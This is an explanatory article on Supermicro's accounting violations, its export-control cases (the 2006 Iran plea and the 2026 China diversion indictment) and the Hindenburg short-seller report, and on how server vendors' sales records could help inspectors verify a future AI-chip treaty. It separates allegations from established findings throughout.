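# Supermicro's accounting and export-control controversy and the reliability of AI chip sales records

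## How a server sale is recorded and why treaty inspectors would want the records

Super Micro Computer, Inc., or Supermicro, is an American company that builds servers, many of them around the chips that train and run artificial intelligence. Since 2024 it has faced accusations over its accounting and its exports. A short seller (an investor that profits when a share price falls) accused it of false accounting, its auditor resigned, and it published its annual accounts months late. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged a co-founder and two associates with sending servers to China in breach of US export controls. One associate has pleaded guilty, the co-founder denies the charges, and the company is not a defendant.

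Supermicro's accounting and export-control controversies matter to more than its shareholders. An international agreement to limit AI would probably limit chips, and inspectors would then need to find out how many chips each country has. Companies such as Supermicro hold many of the records they could use to do this.

### The companies between the chip and its user

The chips in question are accelerators, such as Nvidia's H100, H200 and B200, which do the heavy arithmetic of AI. Nvidia designs its accelerators and pays contract factories to make them. It sells many of them to server vendors such as Supermicro, which mount them, commonly eight to a machine, alongside processors, memory, networking and cooling. The vendor sells the finished server to the organisation that will run it, called the end user, or to a reseller. Nvidia's invoices for these accelerators therefore show how many Supermicro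 bought, but the customer's name first appears in Supermicro's own files.

Supermicro is one of several such vendors and competes with Dell and Hewlett Packard Enterprise. It was founded in 1993, is based in San Jose, and, according to Supermicro's *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026), manufactures in the United States, Taiwan and the Netherlands. Hindenburg Research's short-seller report, *Super Micro*, gives a sales breakdown taken from the company's own filings and presentations. Servers and storage systems made up 92% of net sales in 2023. In the quarter to June 2024, 61% of revenue came from the United States, 24% from Asia and 10% from Europe. Large data centres and makers of specialised equipment accounted for 64% of that quarter's sales, and a category that includes resellers accounted for 34%. So for up to about a third of that quarter's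 sales, the recorded customer could be a company that never planned to run the machine.

Some end users are very large. The Straits Times' *What is Super Micro, the firm named in Singapore's AI chips probe?* describes a US cluster of more than 100,000 H100s, which Supermicro helped build for Elon Musk's xAI. Others are cloud companies that rent out computing on servers they run, so the people using the accelerators may be in a different country from the company that holds them.

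### One server, from order to delivery

Practice varies between vendors, but if a cloud company in Southeast Asia bought a server with eight H100s through a reseller, the sale would leave roughly the following records.

The reseller sends the vendor a purchase order listing the model, number of machines, price, billing address and delivery address. The two addresses can be in different countries. The vendor enters the order in its own system under a number that also appears on later documents.

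Before the vendor sets a machine aside for this customer, its export-compliance staff check the names on the order against US government lists of restricted parties. They also ask for an end-user statement, a signed document that names the organisation that will run the server, gives the address where it will be kept, and usually includes a promise not to send it elsewhere without permission. The customer supplies nearly all the information in the statement. Prosecutors in the 2026 case allege that the defendants used false documents at this stage to get internal approval for the servers.

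The accelerators arrive at the factory from Nvidia with their own serial numbers, and the vendor books them into stock. A careful vendor keeps a build record that ties the serial numbers of the eight accelerators in a server to the serial number on its case. This is the most useful document in the chain for counting chips, because it identifies individual accelerators, whereas an order gives only a quantity. The label on the case is weaker evidence, since someone can peel it off and stick it on another machine.

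Shipping adds a packing list, a carrier's waybill and, for a server that leaves the United States, an electronic export filing with the US government. The filing lists the value, the product's export classification, the final recipient and any licence number. A server from the Taiwanese or Dutch factory goes through a different customs authority, so several governments hold the filings for one vendor's sales.

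The vendor then issues an invoice and enters the sale in its ledger. Under revenue recognition rules, a sale may count as income once control of the goods passes to the buyer, which depends largely on the shipping terms. Supermicro's financial year ends in June, so a server that leaves the factory on 30 June and arrives on 3 July may belong to either year, depending on whether the buyer takes control at the factory or on delivery.

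The last record of the sale is the proof of delivery, signed on receipt. After that, the vendor collects few records about the machine. A warranty claim or repair request may show that someone still has it, but if the reseller sells it on, the reseller keeps the invoice for that second sale.

### Five claims that a sales record can support

An inspector might want to draw five conclusions from these records: that a sale happened, when it happened, how many accelerators it covered, who holds them, and where they are. Any one of these can be false even if the other four are true.

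The vendor is well placed to know whether and when a sale happened, but it also has the strongest motive to misstate both, because investors judge it by its revenue. Treaty inspectors would need accurate dates to check compliance with a cap. If the cap applied on 31 December, a sale recorded in the wrong quarter would put real accelerators on the wrong side of that date.

The number of chips sold is often hard to determine from a ledger, because ledgers record amounts of money. According to the indictment described in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, one Southeast Asian customer bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. If every server held eight accelerators, that sum would buy 80,000 accelerators at an assumed price of $250,000 a server, but only 50,000 at $400,000. An inspector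 would need order lines or build records to tell which number was right.

An inspector most needs to know who holds the accelerators and where, and the vendor depends on others' reports for both. A pass-through company, which orders goods in its own name to send them on to someone else, can place a real order, pay a real invoice and sign for a real delivery. The vendor's records would then be right about the order, payment and delivery but wrong about who ended up with the servers. The U.S. Department of Justice alleges that this is how servers were sent on to China, in unmarked boxes.

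Location can also mislead without any deceit by the vendor. The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences* (2026) reports on a Singapore investigation into several companies, among them the cloud firm Megaspeed. The companies bought servers and exported them through Singapore to Malaysia, and the machines never entered the Singapore market. A count by the buyer's address would have placed them in Singapore. (Supermicro denies that Megaspeed was ever its customer.)

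### Why a chip agreement would start from declarations

No treaty limits AI chips today. One that did would probably begin with declarations, as other arms-control agreements have. Each state would tell its treaty partners how many accelerators it holds and where. Inspectors cannot search a whole country, but they can visit a declared site and count the chips. If a state left out a data centre, its declaration would be false, and other states could call that a breach whatever the data centre was used for.

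Inspectors who visit a declared site can check whether the accelerators there match the state's list, but not whether the list is complete. A state that wanted to cheat would leave a building off it. To find the omission, inspectors need information from outside the state's own account, and sales records are an obvious source. Nuclear safeguards already use this idea. Under the 1997 Model Additional Protocol, which the International Atomic Energy Agency applies, states report their exports of listed nuclear equipment, including the quantity, date and intended place of use. The Agency can then ask the importing state to confirm what the exporter reported.

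State A might declare 100,000 accelerators when the records of all the vendors that sell there show 130,000 delivered. Inspectors ask about the other 30,000, and State A produces papers for 12,000 that its companies sold abroad and 3,000 that they scrapped. That leaves 15,000 unexplained, and inspectors could start looking for them at the delivery addresses in the vendors' files.

The vendors' totals need a check of their own, and the accelerators that came in from the chip designer supply one:

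*stock at the start + accelerators received = accelerators shipped + accelerators scrapped or returned + stock at the end*

If Nvidia's records show that 50,000 accelerators went to a vendor, but the vendor's shipments, returns and stock account for only 45,000, then the vendor did not record where the other 5,000 went.

Diversion, the movement of controlled goods to a destination or user other than the declared one, disrupts the first of these comparisons. Suppose that a pass-through company in State B orders 20,000 accelerators and secretly sends 15,000 of them to State A. The vendors' records place all 20,000 in State B, so they still match State A's declaration, and the discrepancy appears in State B, which can find only 5,000. Vendor records can thus show that accelerators are missing from one country without showing which country has them. This works only if State B is a party to the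 agreement or lets inspectors in, and if nobody has replaced the missing servers with lookalikes.

Comparing sales records with a state's declaration is most useful when the seller is foreign, because a government has less power over a foreign company's files. Accelerators that a state designs, builds and installs at home would appear only in its own companies' books. Second-hand sales would not appear in any vendor's books.

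### Export licences and re-export

Governments already ask vendors some of these questions through export licences, which are official permissions to send particular goods to a particular recipient abroad. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues licences for accelerators and the servers that contain them. US rules also cover re-export from one foreign country to another and transfer within a foreign country, so a server exported lawfully from California to Malaysia still needs a US licence to go on to China. Until November 2026, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), the licence requirement covered some 40 countries, as well as companies anywhere whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting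 GPU Remote Access* (2026), a rule in force since 19 November adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for certain US-based companies. Other governments need not enforce these rules. *Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), from the country's Ministry of Home Affairs, states that Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral controls, although its police do investigate false declarations under Singapore's own law.

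The same rule extends to rented computing. It requires a licence when the exporter knows that the accelerators will go to a data centre that gives companies from China or the other embargoed countries more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed. An H100 rates about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s, or 95 eight-accelerator servers. The duty can arise years after delivery if the data centre takes on new customers. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that BIS expects exporters to obtain and keep records of the checks that a foreign data centre makes on its customers. Ordinary sales files do not include these records.

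### The events, and which of them are established

No trial has tested the smuggling allegations. The facts established so far come from a guilty plea by Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a former Supermicro contractor, and the plea establishes only his own guilt. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reports that he admitted four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls and to obstruct justice. The co-founder, Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, denied the charges in April, according to Bloomberg's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026). The third defendant, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, had not appeared in court when the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 published *假伺服器掩護真走私 美超微案中間人認罪 輝達AI晶片違法轉運大陸* in October. The indictment does not name the manufacturer, but Supermicro's statement of 19 March identifies all three men as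 its associates. The filing and unsealing dates come from *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), and the new trial date comes from Rubenfeld's *Supermicro co-founder's US trial delayed after company receives subpoena* (2026).

Supermicro paid to settle the older accounting case with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, without a trial. For that case and the 2006 plea, the table relies on Hindenburg Research, which stood to profit if the share price fell, though both events are on the public record. The Wall Street Journal's *Indictment of Super Micro Co-Founder Has a Long Backstory* (2026) covers the auditor's departure.

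Shareholder lawsuits are the weakest sources, since they contain only what the plaintiffs hope to prove. A California judge dismissed one for now as too vague (Law360, *Super Micro Fraud Suit Dismissed Over Vague Allegations*). *Super Micro Board Sued Over Alleged China Diversions* (Lotshaw, 2026) describes another. *Supermicro sued by shareholders over claims Nvidia executive's wife knew about illicit* (Morales, 2026) covers a suit that makes claims about a former Supermicro executive whom prosecutors have not charged.

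| Date | Event | Standing | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Supermicro pleads guilty to exporting banned components to Iran | Admitted | Hindenburg Research |
| January 2018 | Liaw and other executives resign | Undisputed | Hindenburg Research |
| August 2018 | Nasdaq delists the company over missing accounts | Undisputed | Hindenburg Research |
| January 2020 | The shares return to Nasdaq | Undisputed | Hindenburg Research |
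| August 2020 | SEC brings accounting charges; Supermicro pays $17.5 million | Settled | Hindenburg Research |
| May 2021 | Liaw returns as a consultant | Undisputed | Hindenburg Research |
| October 2023 | Diversion scheme begins | Alleged against Liaw and Chang; Sun has pleaded guilty | The Indian Express |
| December 2023 | Liaw rejoins the board | Undisputed | Hindenburg Research |
| August 2024 | Hindenburg Research publishes its report | Publication undisputed; contents alleged | The Wall Street Journal |
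| October 2024 | The auditor, EY, resigns | Undisputed | The Wall Street Journal |
| August 2025 | Defendants show dummy servers to Supermicro's own auditors | Alleged | U.S. Department of Justice |
| 17 March 2026 | Prosecutors file the indictment, unsealed two days later | Filing undisputed; contents alleged | *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* |
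| 1 April 2026 | Liaw pleads not guilty | Charges denied | Bloomberg |
| 10 June 2026 | Court moves Liaw's trial to March 2027 | Court record | Rubenfeld |
| August 2026 | Supermicro reports that current senior managers did not know of the alleged scheme | Company's own finding | 聯合新聞網 |
| 8 October 2026 | Sun pleads guilty to four counts | Admitted | The Indian Express |
| 16 October 2026 | Law360 reports a shareholder's suit against directors and officers | Alleged | Lotshaw |
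| 12 November 2026 | Singapore complains of "limited cooperation" from Supermicro | Disputed by the company | The Straits Times |
| 19 November 2026 | Tom's Hardware reports a shareholder suit over a former executive's knowledge | Alleged | Morales |

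## Official findings against the company before 2024

US authorities brought two sets of cases against Supermicro before 2024, one over banned exports to Iran and the other over its accounts. The sales in both were largely real, but the company misstated the export status of goods it knew were going to Iran, and in the accounting case it recorded sales too early.

### Motherboards to Iran by way of Dubai

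In September 2006 Supermicro pleaded guilty to a felony charge of exporting controlled goods without a licence. LawFuel's *One of First Convictions in Country for Exporting National Security Items* reprints the prosecutors' announcement. The company admitted that in December 2001 and January 2002 it sold 300 motherboards to Super Net, a Dubai company, knowing they would go on to Iran. Super Net paid $27,600 for the boards, and the judge fined Supermicro $150,000.

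Two agencies also settled civil cases over a longer series of shipments. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Proposed Charging Letter* lists twelve alleged violations. Six were exports of servers, motherboards and computer cases through the United Arab Emirates to Iran between September 2001 and March 2003. Three were sales Supermicro made when it knew, or had reason to know, where the goods would end up. The other three were false declarations to the US government that the goods needed no licence. Supermicro paid the bureau $125,400, 95% of the maximum penalty, without admitting or denying the allegations, so its admission covers only the 300 motherboards. It paid another $179,327 to the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which enforces US sanctions. According to OFAC's *Enforcement Information for December 1, 2006* (2006), Supermicro had not reported the matter voluntarily.

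Super Net was a pass-through company, so even an accurate invoice would have shown all 300 motherboards going to Dubai. In a separate case against Super Net, the Bureau of Industry and Security alleged that the firm had ordered goods for customers in Iran and forwarded them there.

The better clues were in records other than the orders and invoices. According to Burns (2007), a post on an export-law blog, the government alleged that a Supermicro employee named Abreu described one shipment in an email as "motherboards to Iran". Abreu, who had earlier written to colleagues about the embargo, agreed to pay a fine. UPI (2007) reports that Mohammad Ali Mayssami admitted paying a $4,000 cheque into Supermicro's bank account in February 2003 at the request of his father in Iran.

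The 2006 case is old and involved small sums. Supermicro started a new export-control programme in February 2004, and prosecutors said in 2006 that they had monitored its exports since then and found no further violations. Even so, Gerut (2026) points out in *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers to China* that the route resembles the one alleged in the 2026 indictment, with goods sold to a country where the sale was legal and then shipped to one where it was not. In 2006, however, prosecutors charged the company itself and none of its founders.

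### Two years without accounts

Supermicro's accounting problems became public in 2017. On 3 August it announced its results for the year to June, and a few weeks later it said it could not file its annual report on time. Its audit committee, the directors who oversee the accounts, had begun an investigation. The annual report the company eventually filed, reproduced by CapEdge, describes an investigation focused mainly on revenue recognition, in which outside lawyers brought in forensic accountants. In September 2017 the company said it could not say when the review would end (AIwire, 2017).

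The company then filed no annual or quarterly reports until May 2019. Nasdaq suspended trading in its shares in August 2018 and formally delisted them in March 2019. Many accounts, including the short seller's, date the delisting to the suspension. The shares returned to Nasdaq in January 2020.

Shortly before the suspension, Supermicro (2018) told investors that it had reviewed hundreds of transactions and found none whose revenue it could not "ultimately" recognise. It had not yet decided whether to correct its earlier accounts. In November 2018 it concluded that investors could not rely on its figures for the three fiscal years to June 2017. It restated them in the annual report it filed on 17 May 2019.

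Supermicro did not publish audited figures for the year to June 2017 until more than 22 months after the year ended. It published its figures for the two previous years on time, but they were wrong. US law requires a listed company's annual report to include an auditor's opinion, so the errors had passed through two audits.

### The practices in the SEC's order

On 25 August 2020 the SEC settled with Supermicro, its former chief financial officer Howard Hideshima and its chief executive Charles Liang in separate orders. Hideshima had also signed the 2006 settlement over the Iran exports. The SEC's *In the Matter of Charles Liang* (2020) describes how the company came to record sales too early. Executives pressed employees to maximise revenue at the end of each quarter. The company also relied on salespeople to notice contract terms that affect when a sale can be recorded, without training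 them in revenue recognition.

Under the accounting rules of the time, a company could generally record a sale as revenue once it had delivered the goods and was reasonably sure of payment. If the contract gave the customer a real right to reject the goods, the company usually also had to wait for the customer to accept them.

At the end of some quarters, Supermicro employees sent goods to other companies' warehouses, recorded the sale, and paid the storage fees until the customer took delivery. In other cases, Supermicro asked its freight forwarder, the company arranging the transport, to hold the goods until the customer was ready for them. Sometimes it recorded the sale while the goods were still in its own warehouse.

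Supermicro also shipped some goods before the delivery dates that customers had agreed to or specified, so that the revenue would fall in the current quarter. For the same reason, it shipped some products that employees knew were incomplete or wrongly assembled. These shipments make it harder to count working machines, because the packing list and invoice for an unfinished server can look the same as those for a working one.

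Supermicro also recorded more than $45 million in sales to one large customer too early over the three years. The customer's purchase orders specified "FOB Destination", which means that a sale is complete only when the goods reach the place the customer has named, but Supermicro recorded the sales when the goods shipped. According to Hindenburg Research, the SEC also found that Supermicro improperly changed shipment terms. Near the end of a quarter, such a change can move a sale from one period to another.

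Supermicro also recorded sales to customers who had not yet accepted the goods and whose contracts let them return products that did not meet their specifications. In other cases it recorded the sale on the day of shipment but kept the bill of lading, the document a customer ordinarily needs to collect a shipment, until the customer paid. It recorded the price of some extended warranties at once, when it should have spread the income over the life of the warranty.

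The largest sum involved a distributor that bought hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of products and often paid months late. Supermicro had learned several times that the distributor relied on money from its own customers to pay. The SEC found that Supermicro should have waited for the cash before recording the revenue, but had recorded more than $150 million at the time of shipment.

Adding the $45 million brings the total to more than $195 million. Hindenburg Research, citing the SEC's order, puts it at over $200 million for the three years.

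The SEC also found that Supermicro understated its expenses. The company set money aside to reimburse customers for joint marketing, then used it to pay other bills, including the cost of storing goods at the end of a quarter. This made the sales it had recorded too early harder to detect, because an auditor looking for a sudden rise in warehouse costs might not have checked the marketing fund. Separately, Supermicro overvalued its inventory by failing to write down goods it no longer held for sale.

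### The penalties and the lack of an admission

Supermicro paid a $17.5 million penalty. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Super Micro Computer, Inc.*, Hideshima paid a $50,000 penalty and gave up $260,844 plus $40,212 in interest. The SEC put their payments into a fund for investors who had lost money.

The order required Liang to repay the company $2,122,000 in profits from share sales, although the SEC did not charge him with misconduct. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 law on corporate accounting, a chief executive must repay such profits if misconduct leads the company to restate its accounts, even if someone else was responsible.

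None of the three admitted or denied the findings. According to the SEC (2020), the company agreed to stop violating the rules on reporting, record-keeping and internal accounting controls, as well as two anti-fraud provisions that do not require proof of intent. The SEC also found that Hideshima had knowingly circumvented some of the company's controls.

### Real sales with the wrong dates

When Supermicro filed its corrected accounts, it told its business partners that the main issue was when it had recognised sales, and that all the sales it had previously reported "reflected actual revenues" (Supermicro, 2019). The company had an obvious interest in this description, but it is broadly consistent with the SEC's case. The SEC's main complaint was that Supermicro had recorded revenue too early, and its order does not accuse the company of inventing customers.

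Auditors call it a cut-off error when a company records a real transaction in the wrong period. The error gives investors reading a quarterly report a false picture of growth, and it gives inspectors counting accelerators the wrong location for some machines.

Suppose a vendor in State A sells 100 servers, each holding eight accelerators, to a buyer in State B. The vendor records the sale on 30 June, but the servers are still in a warehouse near its factory. If inspectors use sales records to count each state's accelerators on that date, they will credit State B with 800 that it does not have. State B might honestly declare 10,000 accelerators when the vendor's records show 10,800, and it would then have to explain a gap it did not cause.

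The vendor's own totals would not reveal the mistake. Suppose that it started the year with 1,000 accelerators, received 9,000 more and shipped 8,000, leaving 2,000, but its books show 8,800 shipped and 1,200 left. Both versions add up to 10,000, so a check against the chip designer's deliveries would find nothing wrong. If the 800 accelerators wrongly recorded as shipped were in the vendor's own warehouse, inspectors could find them by counting the stock. If they were in a third party's warehouse, the vendor's stock would match its books, and the 800 might also be missing from State A's declaration.

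A genuine delivery receipt dated 8 July would settle the question. Without one, a state that had hidden 800 accelerators could exploit honest mistakes of this kind by claiming that the vendor had booked the sale early and the machines were still in transit.

The error can also last longer in a count of accelerators than in the accounts. If the 800 arrive in July but the vendor books another 800 early on 30 September, its revenue for the July to September quarter is correct, because the early sale it gains offsets the one it loses. But the total number of accelerators recorded as delivered to State B is still 800 too high on 30 September, and it will be wrong at the end of every quarter until the vendor stops booking sales early.

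Not all of the money in the SEC's case would translate into misplaced accelerators. Supermicro recorded the $150 million in sales to the distributor too early, since payment was still uncertain. The SEC did not dispute in that finding that the goods had shipped, so a count based on shipments could still have been right, although the distributor's customers might have been anywhere. The $45 million is closer to the example. At the server prices assumed earlier, $250,000 to $400,000, it would correspond to 900 to 1,440 accelerators over three years, though Supermicro's actual sales in those years were of older equipment.

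### What the settlement can establish about later years

A settled order carries less weight than a verdict because the SEC investigates and writes the findings, and no court tests the evidence. The findings in the order regarding Liang do not bind anyone else in any other proceeding, and they are treated as admitted by him only to prevent him from using bankruptcy to escape what he owes under the order. The restatement is stronger evidence that the accounts were wrong, because the company withdrew its old figures and published new ones. Supermicro (2020) said that these corrections had already dealt with the matters in the settlement and that no more were necessary.

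For later years, the order is most useful as a guide to what to check. An inspector of a server vendor's books would have good reason to compare invoices with delivery receipts around the end of each quarter and to ask for a list of every outside warehouse the vendor pays for. The order covers a period ending in June 2017, so it cannot show whether employees kept booking sales early after that. It therefore cannot be used to test Supermicro's 2019 statement that it had improved its internal controls, Hindenburg Research's August 2024 claim that the old practices had resumed, or the fiscal 2024 accounts, which the company published late.

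## The short seller's report of August 2024

On 27 August 2024 the short seller Hindenburg Research accused Supermicro of returning to its old accounting practices. Hindenburg also accused the company of hiding dealings with the chief executive's relatives, and of letting its products reach Russia and a Chinese group on a US watchlist. The report ran to 19,000 words, according to Fortune (2024). Supermicro was then worth about $35 billion, sixteen times its value at the end of 2021.

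The report's claims about exports matter most for counting chips. The firm made them by comparing what Supermicro had told investors about its sales with customs records that Supermicro did not write. Treaty inspectors would have to make similar comparisons.

### Three months of research and a bet on the share price

Hindenburg Research spent three months on the investigation. It interviewed former employees, customers, distributors and competitors, read court files, and searched company registries in Taiwan, Hong Kong, Turkey and California. It also analysed more than 45,000 import and export transactions from Tradesparq, a commercial service that collects customs records.

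The firm had bet against Supermicro's shares before publishing its report, and it disclosed this. The shares fell more than 20% the next day, according to SiliconANGLE's *Supermicro shares drop on short seller claim of ‘accounting red flags’* (2024). Supermicro also announced that day that it would file its annual report late, so it is unclear how much of the fall the accusations caused.

A short seller has a reason to choose the worst reading of an ambiguous fact. It also has a reason to avoid claims that the company can quickly disprove, since the price would then recover. Its claims are better judged by whether someone else could check them than by its motives. Anyone can look up a Taiwanese shareholding or buy the same customs data. The interviews are harder to check, because nearly all the people quoted are anonymous and some were repeating what they had heard. One former executive thought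 Liaw had been involved in the earlier accounting violations, saying that "based on the investigation, it sounds like it was Wally".

### Shipments at the end of the quarter

The accounting claims rest partly on a lawsuit that Bob Luong, Supermicro's former head of global services, filed in April 2024. Luong alleged that in the quarter to December 2020, a few months after the SEC settlement, the company recorded services income as hardware income to improve its reported margins. He also alleged that it booked sales of equipment before it could deliver or install it, and of products that were faulty or unfinished. He said the company put him on leave and later fired him for reporting this.

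A former salesperson described a different practice to Hindenburg Research. Near the end of a quarter, sales staff would ask a distributor such as Avnet to forecast an order of, say, 50 units. Supermicro would ship part of the order, and about 45 days later someone would find a reason why the rest had fallen through. This breaks accounting rules only if the company recorded income for units it had not shipped, and the salesperson said only "Accounting problem maybe". An Avnet employee said that Supermicro's stock built up at the distributor but that Avnet had paid for it, which would make it a sale even if Avnet could not resell all the goods.

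An employee of Genesis Cloud, a European company that rents out AI computing, said that Supermicro sent it pre-production servers in June 2023, the last month of the financial year, and described them as production models. An employee of Crusoe AI, an American cloud company, described an order with 1,000 accelerators that Supermicro shipped at the end of March 2024. About 40% failed at first, but they worked after Crusoe's staff removed, cleaned and reinstalled the cards.

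These complaints matter less for counting chips than for the accounts. Crusoe had 1,000 accelerators in its building whether or not they worked on arrival, and an inspector would count them all. Partial shipments would cause more trouble, because an inspector who relied on purchase orders would record 50 machines for the distributor when the packing list might show 20.

Later events mostly counted against the accounting claims but did not disprove them. A board committee sampled sales from April 2023 to June 2024 and did not disagree with any of the company's decisions about when to record them, but the quarter in Luong's complaint was before that period. Supermicro (2025) filed its overdue accounts in February 2025 and did not restate any earlier ones.

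### The return of former executives

Hindenburg Research named several executives who left in early 2018, during the accounting investigation, and later came back. Liaw, who had run international sales, was back on the board by the end of 2023. Salim Fedel, a former vice president of sales, returned in October 2020, less than three months after the SEC settlement. Phidias Chou, the former head of worldwide sales, attended a meeting with chief executive Charles Liang in April 2024. A Taiwanese university described him as "deputy CEO" at the time, though another article about the meeting called him a consultant. Hideshima, the former finance chief, became a consultant to a company run by Liang's brother.

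Nobody disputes that these people returned, but what they did before they left is less clear. The SEC had brought accounting charges against Hideshima, but the accusations against the other three came from Luong's lawsuit and former colleagues. The board committee later judged the rehiring reasonable, though it found lapses in how the company supervised the returning staff.

After Liaw was indicted in March 2026, his return seemed a more serious warning than it had in 2024. But the charges, which he denies, concern exports and do not support the claim that he took part in the earlier accounting violations.

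### The chief executive's brothers

Supermicro buys many of its parts from Ablecom and Compuware, two Taiwanese companies run by Liang's brothers Steve and Bill. Liang and his wife own 10.5% of Ablecom, and a sibling of Liaw owns 11.7%. Both companies are related parties, so Supermicro must disclose its dealings with them because of their ties to its managers. Hindenburg Research took its total of $983 million in payments over three years, about 7% of Supermicro's cost of sales, from Supermicro's own disclosures.

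The short seller objected to Supermicro's dealings with the brothers' companies. Supermicro supplied many of the components, which those companies assembled into server cases, motherboards and power supplies and sold back to Supermicro. If a family company charges too little, Supermicro's profit margin looks better than it is, and the loss appears only in private accounts that investors cannot see. If it charges too much, money passes from Supermicro's shareholders to the family. The short seller showed that the arrangement made either possible, but it had no price data to show that either had happened.

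It also listed companies that it thought Supermicro should have disclosed:

- **Aeon Lighting Technology and Aeon Biotech.** Liang's youngest brother, James, owns most of both companies, which make server parts at the site Supermicro shares with Ablecom. A former sales director said that Aeon was a supplier.
- **Ablestnet.** Bill Liang is a director of this reseller, which works from the same building as Compuware.
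- **Leadtek.** Ablecom and Compuware bought nearly 30% of this Taiwanese computer company in November 2023, and two of Liang's brothers joined its board the next month. Leadtek makes 70% to 80% of its revenue in China, and its spokesman said that it used Supermicro motherboards.
- **Lambda.** Supermicro invested in this American cloud company in February 2024. Lambda was also its customer, and in June Supermicro announced a $600 million deal to sublet data-centre space to it.

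The same board committee examined these claims and, according to Supermicro's *Form 8-K* (2024), concluded that the company had already disclosed some of the parties and did not need to disclose others. One had become a related party during the year to June 2024 and would appear in the next annual report. The company did not name it, but the dates would fit Leadtek or Lambda. Since that annual report was not yet out in August 2024, omitting the party was not a breach at the time.

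Supermicro's dealings with disclosed related parties have continued. *Note 13. Commitments and Contingencies* in its accounts lists $148.9 million of binding purchase commitments to them at 30 June 2025.

None of this directly concerns the number of accelerators, since the brothers' companies make the parts around them. But at the end of 2023 Supermicro rented about 160,000 square feet in Taiwan from Ablecom and Compuware, including warehouse space. An inspector looking for servers that Supermicro had recorded as sold but not yet shipped would need to search there too.

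### Supermicro products in Russia

After Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, the United States restricted exports of computers and components to Russia. Supermicro told investors that it had stopped selling there and had "not recorded revenue" from the country since the day before the invasion.

Hindenburg Research searched Tradesparq for "Supermicro" and "Super Micro" as exporter, importer or brand. It found that $60.7 million of Supermicro products entered Russia between January 2020 and the invasion of Ukraine, and about $210 million between the invasion and June 2024. The monthly average roughly tripled, from about $2.4 million before the invasion to $7.4 million after it.

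The route also changed. Before the war, Supermicro and two large distributors shipped three-quarters of the goods. After it began, Supermicro's direct exports appear to have stopped, as the company had said. Ten outside companies then handled two-thirds of the shipments, and more than 220 others handled the rest. Only eight of them seem to have sent Supermicro products to Russia before. The largest were in Turkey, China and the United Arab Emirates, which the US government had named as likely transit points for restricted goods.

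The most detailed example concerns Niagara Computers, a Moscow distributor that had sold Supermicro products since at least 1999. Supermicro exported to it directly until the day of the invasion. Other exporters then took over:

| Period | Exporter to Niagara | Declared value |
|---|---|---|
| July 2022 to February 2023 | Business Development International, California | $5.8 million |
| January to October 2023 | Alfament and AMD Ithalat, Turkey | $8.3 million |
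| March to December 2023 | Koc Gemicilik, Turkey | $32.1 million |

Business Development International had an office less than two miles from Supermicro's headquarters. Its chief executive, Dmitri Garanov, was also chairman and majority owner of Niagara. The company's finance chief, who had previously worked for one of Supermicro's authorised partners, confirmed by phone that he ran both. The three Turkish companies had all registered within about two months of the invasion. The United States sanctioned Koc Gemicilik in June 2024 for smuggling restricted goods to Russia, which independently supports that part of the account.

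Another of Supermicro's authorised partners, the distributor Beiliande, sent about $10.25 million of its products to Russia from Shenzhen and Hong Kong between November 2022 and November 2023.

### How the ledger and the customs data can both be right

Suppose Supermicro sells 100 servers to a distributor in Taiwan. Its invoice names the distributor, and its ledger records the revenue as Taiwanese. The distributor sells 40 of the servers to a trader in Hong Kong, who sells them to an importer in Moscow. Russian customs then record the arrival of 40 Supermicro servers. Supermicro can still truthfully say it has recorded no revenue from Russia, because its ledger includes only the sale to the distributor.

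So the customs data do not show that Supermicro lied about its revenue. Shareholders who sued in October 2024 described its assurances more broadly. According to BFA Law's *Class Action Complaint for Violation of the Federal Securities Laws* (2024), the company had repeatedly said that it did not sell its products in Russia. That could still be true if other sellers made every sale to Russia. But if Hindenburg Research's figures are right, it would have been false to say that Supermicro's products were not reaching Russia.

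Supermicro has since acknowledged the general problem. In a July 2026 letter to partners about an inquiry in Taiwan, its chief revenue officer called managing a "multi-tier distribution model" an industry-wide challenge (Thauberger, 2026).

A vendor's sales records can contain clues even if they list only the first buyer. If a distributor in a country neighbouring Russia doubles its orders just as sales to Russia stop, the records will show the increase. Exports of Supermicro products to Kazakhstan, for example, rose 565% in 2022, according to Tradesparq's data. But the customs data cannot show who sold the goods to the exporter. Hindenburg Research believed that Supermicro had knowingly supplied Niagara through the California company, but it had no invoice from Supermicro to that company, which could have bought its stock before the war or from another distributor.

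Treaty inspectors with access to the vendor's files could trace machines found in Russia by using their serial numbers to look up the original buyers and asking those buyers for their sales records. This would also work for accelerators if the vendor had kept build records.

### Weak points in the customs figures

A search by brand name misses any shipment whose paperwork leaves out the brand, and it may include second-hand machines or another company's computer with a Supermicro motherboard inside. Hindenburg Research acknowledged that Tradesparq has no data from some countries and for some pairs of countries, so the true total could be higher. It did not explain how it avoided counting a shipment twice when both the exporting and importing countries had recorded it.

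Traders declared these values to customs. The short seller argued that the real sums might be several times larger, because smugglers charge high prices in a country under sanctions. But that extra money would go to the middlemen, and Supermicro could have received less than the declared value when it first sold the goods. This weakens the short seller's comparison of the $126.6 million that reached Russia in 2023 with 4.9% of Supermicro's sales outside the United States.

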